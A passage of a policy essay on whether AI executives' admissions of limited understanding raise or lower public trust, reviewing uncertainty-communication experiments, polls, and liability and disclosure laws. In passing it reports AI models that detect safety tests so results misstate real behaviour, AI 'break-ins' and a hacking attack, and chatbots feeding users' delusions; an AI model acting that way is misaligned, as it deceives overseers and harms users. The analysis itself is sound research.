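In August 2026 Amodei conceded that AI has a problem with public trust, saying people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). That worry is about motives, whereas admissions of limited understanding raise doubts about competence. Such admissions could raise or lower trust, because a listener may think better of an executive for his candour but worse of his product. Psychologists have run large experiments on how people react when statisticians and health agencies admit uncertainty, and a few on warnings about AI, but none directly tests a statement like Amodei's.

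### Five things an admission could change

Suppose a nurse hears an AI executive say that nobody fully understands his company's model. The remark could change:

- her trust in the speaker, meaning whether she thinks he is honest and competent
- her trust in the product, such as whether she believes what the chatbot tells her about a drug dose
- how dangerous she thinks AI is
- how willing she is to use the chatbot
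- whether she wants the government to regulate AI

She might decide that the executive is honest, stop asking about doses, and keep using the chatbot to write emails. Surveys suggest that many people combine these attitudes in ways that look inconsistent. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66 per cent of people across 47 countries used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. Just Capital, which surveys Americans about corporate behaviour, found that the heaviest users of AI were the most likely to support slowing its development. Among daily users, 78 per cent wanted developers to pause or slow down so that each release could be evaluated more carefully.

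Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans. People who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government were more inclined to. An admission that lowered trust in companies might therefore raise support for regulation, but these findings are correlations, and the survey did not test the effect of admissions.

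Trust is also different from trustworthiness. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes trustworthiness as a property of the communicator and trust as something the audience does. If a parent believed that ChatGPT's safeguards worked equally well throughout a conversation, OpenAI's post about long conversations should have made her trust the product less. If the company had kept her trust by saying nothing, she would have been worse informed and her child less safe. But she could overreact, for example by refusing to let a chatbot check her spelling because nobody can explain its weights.

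Researchers do not always separate warranted trust from excessive trust. One questionnaire, printed in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), includes the statement "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself". Agreement counts as trust, but for many decisions it would be better if people trusted the system less. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of how the public perceives AI, warns that excessive trust can lead people to rely on AI too heavily.

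### When statisticians admit uncertainty

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the number with a sentence saying that there was "some uncertainty" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 for people who saw it alone, 4.31 for those who saw the range, and 3.51 for those who read the vague sentence.

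Psychologists often describe such a gap with a measure called Cohen's *d*:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Compared with the number alone, the vague sentence lowered trust by 0.75 standard deviations (*d* = 0.75). The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who read the vague sentence would have about a 70 per cent chance of trusting the number less than a random person who saw the number alone. The range lowered trust by only 0.17 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance.

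Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four online experiments:

| Outcome | Effect of a range (*d*) | Effect of a vague sentence (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people behind it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Trust in the people behind the number fell much less than trust in the number itself, even when the admission was vague. Prior opinions made little difference to how people reacted. In the migration experiment, people who disliked immigration trusted the statistics less to begin with but responded to the uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article. Those who saw a range around the unemployment rate noticed that the rate was uncertain but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

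Kerr and colleagues tested the same idea on 10,519 people in 12 countries in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent made people rate the number as slightly less trustworthy but did not affect how trustworthy they found its source. From their two studies, they concluded that saying only that uncertainty exists can damage trust in both the number and its source.

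AI executives mostly make the vague kind of admission. "We do not understand how our own AI creations work" doesn't indicate how much they don't understand. On this evidence, a developer would probably lose less trust by publishing a failure rate with its margin of error. But numbers may not help people judge how serious the ignorance is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the range, readers hardly changed their sense of how uncertain the number was. A listener might also react the same way to a developer that can explain half of its model's answers and one that can explain almost none.

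The vague sentence may also have reduced trust more because it made the number seem more uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues write that the loss of trust is "not entirely inappropriate" if readers had never considered that the number might be uncertain. Many chatbot users are probably in that position.

### Openness about vaccines and drugs

Health agencies have faced a harder choice than statisticians, because openness about a vaccine's faults may discourage people from getting it. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, which compared vague, reassuring messages with open ones that described either good or bad features of a vaccine. Openness about bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague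 reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

This is the best evidence that trust in a speaker and willingness to use a product can move in opposite directions. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen also treats the lost willingness as reasonable. He calls the hesitancy "reason-based", so the authorities can still explain why the vaccine may be worth having. But the experiments show how people respond to unwelcome facts, such as a known side effect, and an executive who says he does not understand his model gives people very few facts.

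A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, replaced a web page stating there was no link between vaccines and autism. The new page stated that studies had not ruled out a link. Robert Böhm and colleagues showed 2,989 American adults the old page, the new page or neither, and published the results in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026). Readers of the new page thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less.

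The two results are compatible if people gain trust when an agency is open about real doubts and lose it when the agency exaggerates them. Böhm's co-author Lau Lilleholt Harpviken takes roughly this view in University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), warning against doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". But the new CDC page also claimed that "Studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities", as quoted in CIDRAP's *Words matter*. That accusation is likely to reduce trust in the agency making it, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from the uncertainty. Readers may also have been right to lose trust in an agency that was misrepresenting the science.

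For AI, the comparison suggests that an overstated admission could mislead too, if it left listeners thinking that developers know nothing about their models.

The drug trial by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin is the most encouraging study for anyone who wants users to act on an admission of ignorance. According to Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011), they randomly assigned 2,944 American adults to different explanations of two pairs of drugs. One pair consisted of two heartburn drugs, one of which the FDA had approved eight years before the other. The older drug was chosen by 34 per cent of people who received no explanation and 53 per cent of those told that it takes time to establish the safety of new drugs. The difference is 19 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points if the groups were of equal size.

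In the other pair, one drug had lowered cholesterol and the other had reduced heart attacks. A short explanation that lowering cholesterol does not always reduce heart attacks raised the share choosing the second drug from 59 to 71 per cent. Adding explicit advice about which drug to ask for made no difference to either choice, so people could work out for themselves how to act on a clear statement of what was unknown.

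Many participants had started with too much confidence, and a quarter believed that the FDA approves only drugs without serious side effects. The explanation corrected that mistake and gave them a way to act on what they learned. A chatbot user who learns that a new model has a short safety record can choose an older one only if the company still offers it. The choices in the trial were also hypothetical, and they measured willingness to use a drug, not trust in its maker.

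### Admitting a problem before someone else reveals it

Trial lawyers sometimes reveal a client's weakness before the other side can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. In a 1993 study by Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle, mock jurors were less inclined to think a defendant guilty if his own lawyer had told them about his earlier convictions than if the prosecutor had. In 2005, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen also found that people rated a company in a crisis as more credible when the company itself disclosed the problem.

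The benefit can disappear if the audience sees the disclosure as a tactic. In a 2003 study by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams, stealing thunder stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to jurors. Opponents of AI executives do the same. When Amodei repeated his warning about a jobs crisis shortly after announcing a powerful new model, Altman called it "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

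In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an early statement turns out to be wrong. In November 2020, 328 British adults imagined a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60 per cent effective. The others read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things nobody knew yet. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer to 40 per cent.

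Both groups trusted the representative equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap of *d* = 0.34. The admission protected the cautious representative even though he was also wrong, as the true figure fell outside the range he gave. The confident version also promised that the government would be able to lift its restrictions, while the cautious one said only that it might, so part of the gap may reflect a broken promise.

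These experiments suggest that developers benefit from admitting their limits early. Altman's assurance in 2024 that the models' behaviour was "extremely well characterized" resembles the confident announcement, and the Hugging Face attack resembles the bad news. Brockman conceded after the attack that OpenAI had underestimated its models, which probably gave the company little of the protection that comes from admitting limits in advance.

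### Experiments with warnings about AI

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, come closest to testing an admission about a chatbot's limits. They randomly assigned 500 people to either see an ordinary disclaimer or work through a set of cards about the risks of language models. Some cards dealt specifically with health, and some explained how the risks arise from the way the models work. All participants then saw the same five health conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

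The cards lowered trust in the chatbots for health information by *d* = 0.45, and the health-specific cards lowered it further. But they did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. People became less willing to use a chatbot instead of a search engine for medical questions, but they still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship. That preference is worrying because several of the lawsuits described earlier concern users who had become emotionally attached to a chatbot.

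Some of this fall in trust was probably healthy. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt most confident about when to rely on them. The cards narrowed these differences. But people who saw the cards also had to rate each one's importance and write down their thoughts, which the others did not do. This extra time thinking about risks may explain part of the result, and a user who hears a remark on television would not think about the risks for that long.

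*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports another experiment, in which some participants saw a general warning before talking to a language model that was trying to change their opinions. The warning helped protect them from being persuaded. Resistance to a manipulative model is a better sign of useful caution than a lower score on a trust questionnaire.

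Stories about AI catastrophe mainly affect how risky people think AI is. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American. In two of the experiments, headlines about existential risk raised participants' rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried participants more than existential risk throughout. The experiments used rewritten news headlines, so they provide little evidence of how an executive's own words would affect trust in him.

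A live event seems to have had a larger effect, though the evidence is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after an audience at Harvard heard a talk and a discussion, its median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Those who already knew most about the subject changed their estimates least. The study had no comparison group, and people who chose to attend may have been unusually interested in the subject.

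The evidence is mixed on whether explaining a model's answers would restore any trust a developer loses by admitting ignorance. *Not someone, but something* (2025), an essay on medical AI, cites a clinical study in which detailed visual explanations did not increase trust or satisfaction. *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025) also cites work that found no benefit from visual explanations. But *Not someone, but something* describes another study in which people trusted an AI system more after it made a mistake, provided they received a plausible reason for it.

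A plausible explanation of a model's behavior can be false, and researchers have no agreed way to check it. Zhou and colleagues note that explanations tend to make people rely on AI more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer could therefore gain trust by giving a poor explanation of its model, while one that admitted it had no explanation would lose some.

### Whether people would react to an AI executive in the same way

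Health agencies and statistical offices do not sell anything to the people they address, but an AI executive who admits ignorance keeps selling the product, and listeners may reasonably ask why. They could credit him for speaking against his own interest, or they could conclude that he is reckless or boasting about the product's power. The experiments on government statistics cannot show which reaction is more common.

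AI developers also admit a different kind of ignorance from the kind most of the experiments above test. Those experiments test what Kerr and colleagues call direct uncertainty, which is about a number or claim itself, rather than indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. A survey's margin of error doesn't usually make people think less of the statistician, but people expect a manufacturer to understand what it makes. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes early American studies of environmental health risks in which most people took a range of estimates as a sign of honesty. In a follow-up, about a third thought the range made the government seem less competent. The loss of perceived competence could easily be greater for a company talking about its own invention.

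The drug trial seems a better match because companies sell drugs for profit, but the explanations came from the researchers and not from the manufacturers. Manufacturers are much less forthcoming when they advertise. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, report that only 13 per cent of the drug advertisements they examined in popular magazines gave any data on how well the drug worked. People in the trial also knew that the FDA had approved both drugs, so they could distrust one and still have a reasonable alternative. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen's study is probably the best guide of these to a company's admission, although it concerned a crisis and not a lasting gap in knowledge.

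No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of an AI executive's admission. Such an experiment could compare the chief executive of a company that sells a chatbot with the head of a public laboratory that offers one for free. Each would give otherwise identical interviews with no admission, a vague admission ("we don't fully understand how it works"), or a measured one ("it agreed with a delusion in 12 per cent of our long test conversations"). Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of the six interviews and then ask about all five outcomes. If the vague admission reduced trust in the chief executive more than trust in the head of the laboratory, the difference would show how much more trust a speaker loses by having something to sell.

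To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between those two effects, at the usual level of significance, the researchers would need roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 31.4 / d²

Detecting a fairly small difference of 0.2 would take 785 people for each interview, or 4,710 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than twice as many.

The researchers should also test whether the admission makes people better at judging which answers to trust. They could give each person 100 answers from the chatbot, 70 right and 30 wrong, and record which ones the person accepts. The figures below are invented.

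| Reaction to the interview | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Good decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No admission: accepts 90% of everything | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| Becomes more careful: accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 56 | 18 | 74 |
| Becomes suspicious: accepts 50% of everything | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Trust falls in the last two rows, but only the careful person makes better decisions. A questionnaire that measures only trust might not distinguish her from the suspicious person. For medical questions, the researchers should give wrong answers more weight, because acting on a wrong dose is usually worse than needlessly checking a correct one.

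### What the polls measure

Americans' trust in AI companies and their leaders is low, but pollsters ask about it in very different ways.

A CNBC poll asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. At least 65 per cent distrusted each of the nine leaders whose results TechSpot reported in August 2026. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted of the nine, at 35 per cent, followed by Altman at 31 per cent. In an Anthropic survey, only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*.

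That 15 per cent is easy to misread, because someone could believe everything Amodei says and still not want his company to make those decisions. Amodei himself has called for outside evaluators and legislation. Such a person would distrust the companies' authority because she had accepted the admission. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) instead measures whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing". A respondent might answer no because she doubts the company's honesty, its competence or its politics.

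People answer differently again when asked about the technology. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adults, taken from 29 May to 1 June 2026, three-quarters thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions. Yet the most common expectation, held by 28 per cent, was that AI would have a somewhat positive effect on their own lives (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*).

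Support for legal controls is more consistent. The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public Distrust* cites a poll in which 79 per cent of Americans favoured government regulation. According to the newsletter Tokenfeed, Anthropic asked in its survey what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, and the most common answer, chosen by 47 per cent, was holding AI companies legally liable for harm. People who want companies held liable for harm do not necessarily think the companies are lying about the risks.

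### Why the trend proves little about admissions

Public concern about AI has not grown steadily as developers' admissions have accumulated, which suggests that the admissions are not the main cause of distrust. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. It was 50 per cent in June 2025, after Altman's remarks in Geneva and Amodei's essay on interpretability, and Axios was still citing a figure of one half in April 2026.

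Pichai's interview on *60 Minutes* fell within the period when concern jumped, but so did the spread of ChatGPT, which tens of millions of people tried for the first time. In many countries outside the United States, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, according to Ipsos surveys of 30 countries used in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. People in all these countries could have seen the admissions, though probably few noticed them.

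The events of 2026 are even harder to separate. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack in July, less than a month before news of the CNBC poll. Common Dreams (2026) also links the industry's unpopularity to data centres, which more than 60 per cent of Americans opposed having in their own area, according to an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll. People were worrying about their jobs, and in October nine states sued OpenAI. If trust fell by 10 points between June and November, a pollster could not tell how much of the drop was due to executives' admissions. Public anxiety may also have prompted some of the admissions, since journalists are more likely to ask executives about dangers their readers already fear.

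Daily polling could narrow the possibilities. Morning Consult tracks dozens of AI brands every day, so a researcher could compare the days before and after a particular statement:

effect ≈ change in trust in the speaker's company − change in trust in its rivals

Subtracting the change in trust in rival companies removes the effect of industry-wide news. It would also remove part of the admission's own effect if listeners took it to apply to every AI company, as Amodei's words often do. The statements of September 2026 are poorly suited to this method because they came within days of one another and of a major product release. Amodei's essay of April 2025 came at a quieter time, but so few ordinary consumers read it that even a daily poll would probably show no change.

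## Whether liability makes developers say less

An AI executive who believes that candour builds trust may still keep quiet, because a plaintiff's lawyer can read her words to a jury. Her company may also decide not to study a danger, to avoid producing bad results that it would have to hand over in a lawsuit.

### How the incentives work

Suppose a developer suspects that long conversations with its chatbot make some users' delusions worse. The developer has to decide whether to study the problem and whether to tell the public.

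1. If it studies the problem and finds that the chatbot does harm, its results can help injured users prove their claims.
2. If it publishes the results, every injured user's lawyer will have them. If it hides them, a lawyer may still obtain them in discovery.
3. If it never studies the problem, there are no results to find, and users may be unable to prove that the chatbot hurt them.
4. The developer therefore has a reason to say little about what it knows, and another reason not to find out.

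Some invented figures show how strong these incentives could be. In this example, the chatbot injures people, causing losses of $100 million. If the developer does no study and says nothing, 10 per cent of claims by value succeed. If it announces that it has not studied the problem, 15 per cent succeed, because the announcement helps users show carelessness. A study costs $3 million. If the developer hides the results, lawyers have an even chance of getting them; 80 per cent of claims succeed if they do, and 10 per cent if they don't. If it publishes the results as a warning, the warning prevents half the injuries, and 60 per cent of the remaining claims succeed.

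| Average cost to the developer | Says nothing | Tells the public |
|---|---|---|
| Does not investigate | $10 million | $15 million |
| Investigates | $48 million | $33 million |

The cheapest choice is to stay ignorant and silent. But a developer that already has the results does better to publish them. If *d* is the chance that lawyers obtain hidden results, hiding them costs, in millions of dollars,

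3 + 10 + 70*d*

which is less than $33 million only when *d* is below 2 in 7, or about 29 per cent. With these figures, liability discourages research more than it discourages candour. A developer that expected the study to clear its chatbot would have more reason to run it.

Something like this may have happened at Meta. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher there, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research.

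### Ignorance as a rational choice

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described this problem in the chemical industry in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). She reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of the chemicals in commerce, and attributed this partly to judge-made law. Courts require an injured person to prove that a chemical can cause her illness, which she usually cannot do without scientific studies. A company that does no research is therefore immune from liability in practice.

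Testing a product does not reliably protect a company from liability. Some states excuse a company whose testing matched the best science of its time, but others do not, and plaintiffs can often choose where to sue. If a jury finds that the tests fell even slightly short of that standard, the company loses the defence and its test results become evidence against it.

The 80 per cent figure does not prove that liability caused the gap, since tests also cost money and Wagner blames markets and regulators too. But California law does create the incentive she describes. Under *Valentine*, the breast implant case, a plaintiff who complains that tests were not done has to show what those tests would have found.

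Wagner separates questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need three million exposed mice and three million unexposed ones. The figure of three million follows from the 3/*n* rule, and nobody runs experiments that large. But a developer could run three million simulated conversations. Developers could therefore reduce much of their ignorance about how their chatbots behave, even if they cannot yet explain the behaviour.

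Wagner's argument covers only latent harms, such as cancers that appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company knows at once what happened, and the developer gains little by not having tested for it. Delusions that worsen as someone uses a chatbot are closer to Wagner's cases because they develop slowly and often have other causes. But the user has a transcript, which is better evidence of exposure than most people poisoned by a chemical have.

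Wagner proposes to reverse the burden of proof. If a company has not published some basic safety tests, a court would presume that its product caused any serious harm it might plausibly have caused. The presumption would apply even if the company had run the tests in secret. In the example, if this raised the share of successful claims to 80 per cent, staying ignorant would cost the developer $80 million, and its cheapest choice would be to investigate and publish.

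This rule would be harsh on chatbot developers. Some ChatGPT users would develop a psychotic disorder even if they had never used it, and OpenAI might have to pay many of them. Wagner accepts that her rule could look like a punishment, but thinks it fair because a company can avoid it by running cheap tests. She also suggests a cap on damages and a grace period of five to ten years, which is far too long for an industry that releases new models every few months.

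The other half of her proposal would make a company immune from liability if it ran a comprehensive set of tests and found little risk, even if later research showed the product to be harmful. This fits AI badly because some models can detect safety tests, so a developer could gain immunity with results that did not reflect how its model behaves with real users.

In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) argues that disclosure rules are not enough and that liability must also make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

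### What happened when hospitals admitted mistakes

Doctors have long feared that admitting an error would invite a lawsuit. In July 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began to investigate every malpractice claim, admit fault where it found an error and offer compensation. Where it found no error, it explained why and defended itself vigorously. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims from before and after the change, between July 1995 and September 2007.

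| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Share of closed claims that the hospital paid | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Total liability costs fell by 59 per cent relative to revenue. Staff kept reporting problems, even though the hospital linked their reports to a programme that might disclose them. They reported 2,660 incidents in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008. But reports had already risen from 360 to 2,622 between 1998 and 2000, so the programme cannot have caused the whole increase.

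The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. A 1994 state law had also limited damages and required patients to give notice before suing. Several of the researchers worked for the health system. Kachalia and colleagues conclude only that a hospital can disclose errors and offer compensation without raising its costs, a modest claim that their data support. They could not separate the effect of disclosing errors from that of offering compensation.

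Many states tried to encourage candour by barring patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, found that these laws increased doctors' liability risk on balance. They used a national insurer's records for about 90 per cent of the doctors in one specialty. The sample included 3,517 claims from 2004 to 2011, according to Relias Media's *Study: Apology Laws Don’t Reduce Malpractice Claims*.

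The apology laws made no difference to surgeons. Among other doctors in the specialty, the number of claims did not change, but according to Newswise each claim was 46 per cent more likely to become a lawsuit, and payments more than doubled. The researchers' explanation is that patients can usually recognise a surgical mistake, such as a sponge left in the body, but a patient whose illness gets worse may not suspect an error until her doctor apologises. She cannot use the apology in court, but it tells her to look for other evidence.

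The records did not show who had apologised, so the study measures the effect of apology laws, not of apologies. An earlier analysis was more favourable to the laws, estimating that they increased settlements by 15 per cent within three to five years.

The Michigan study and the apology-law study are compatible. Michigan's patients received an explanation and, where the hospital was at fault, an offer of money, so they had less reason to sue. The hospital also usually settled in its own name rather than in the names of individual doctors. Apology laws gave patients information but no money, and most of the laws protected only expressions of sympathy, so a doctor's explanation of what had gone wrong could still be used in court.

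AI executives' admissions are much more like the apologies than like Michigan's approach. When OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, it showed families where to look for failures but didn't offer them compensation. A developer could follow Michigan's approach by searching its logs for dangerous replies, contacting the users and offering to pay those it had injured. But responsibility would be harder to establish than it is for a sponge left in a patient, because a developer and a family could disagree for years about whether a chatbot caused a breakdown.

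### Rules that protect candour

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops plaintiffs from using later safety measures as proof of fault. The rule is meant to keep companies from putting off repairs to a dangerous product for fear that the repair will be treated as an admission of fault.

The rule gives repairs much more protection than statements. Brockman's statement that OpenAI had underestimated its models is not a safety measure, and many federal courts do not treat a company's investigation of an accident as one either. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury, as the advisory committee on the Federal Rules of Evidence explained in 1997. In federal court, a family whose child was hurt in 2026 could therefore use the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 as evidence.

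Under the Texas Rules of Evidence, a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer that its product has a defect is admissible to prove the defect. If a court treated ChatGPT as a product, OpenAI could create evidence against itself by writing to its Texas subscribers about a flaw. It would still have a good reason to write, because it could otherwise face a claim for failing to warn them. California protects expressions of sympathy after an accident but not admissions of fault, so a developer's explanation that blamed its own tests could be used against it there.

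A legislature could give developers more protection. Federal law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, though they can use its investigators' factual findings. If a similar rule covered published AI safety tests and cut the share of claims that succeed from 60 to 10 per cent, investigating and publishing would cost the developer in the example $8 million, less than the $10 million cost of not investigating. The warning would still prevent half the injuries. But the people it failed to protect would recover only $5 million of their $50 million in losses, instead of the $30 million they would recover without the rule.

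A safe harbour can require developers to disclose information about their models in exchange for protection from liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one in June 2025 for AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its model's specifications and known failures, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. This arrangement would suit a hospital, whose doctors can read the documents, better than it would suit a teenager using a companion app. If developers had to disclose only the failures they knew about, they might also avoid looking for more, unless the law required them to test.

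### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees may reveal what a company prefers to hide. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation.

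These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An engineer who discovers that a chatbot encourages delusions in individual users would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

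### Laws that require disclosure

If a law compels every developer to publish the same information, none gains by staying quiet. California, New York and the EU have all moved toward requiring this of the largest developers. New York's terms below are those Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
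|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| False statements | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | False statements by a large developer | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission |
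| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way to produce evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require. It also calls on California to strengthen its ability to check what companies report.

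The ban on misleading statements should discourage reassurance more than admissions. An executive who says that his company cannot yet control its models is unlikely to violate the ban, but one who says that the danger is under control might. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. A California Assembly committee analysis lists that exemption among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is small compared with what Anthropic could owe its investors for a misleading prospectus.

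SB 53 also penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of breaking its framework. The group says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not publish them for its Astra models. A vaguer framework would have given the group less basis for its accusation.

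Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known incident of the law's first year. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. Even when a company must report an incident, the public cannot obtain the report under the state's records law, though nothing in SB 53 stops an injured person from demanding a copy from the company in discovery.

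The EU can impose much larger fines. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their most capable models, but the public normally sees a summary at most.

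The code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but it does not stop a national court from considering the facts in the report.

### Whether the lawsuits have silenced AI companies

AI companies have kept making admissions since Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Brockman, Pachocki and Amodei all published theirs after the suit, and Anthropic described its models' break-ins to investors in October. In November, after eight more states had sued, OpenAI disclosed that more capable models are harder to supervise.

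This shows only that the suits did not cause a general silence. Nobody outside the companies can tell which sentences their lawyers deleted or which studies their managers decided not to run. The missing assessments that the Midas Project complained about could be the result of caution or of a hurried release.

Most of the injury suits concern suicide and delusions, not biological weapons. A researcher could count how many of the reports that companies publish with each model give failure rates for each of these risks, before and after the suits. If failure rates for suicide and delusions became rarer and those for biological weapons did not, lawyers' advice would be a plausible cause.

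Liability may also lead developers to drop statements that the public is better off without. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A cautious lawyer would delete an assurance like that before deleting an admission of limited understanding, because a false assurance can be unlawful in itself.

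### The rewards for speaking

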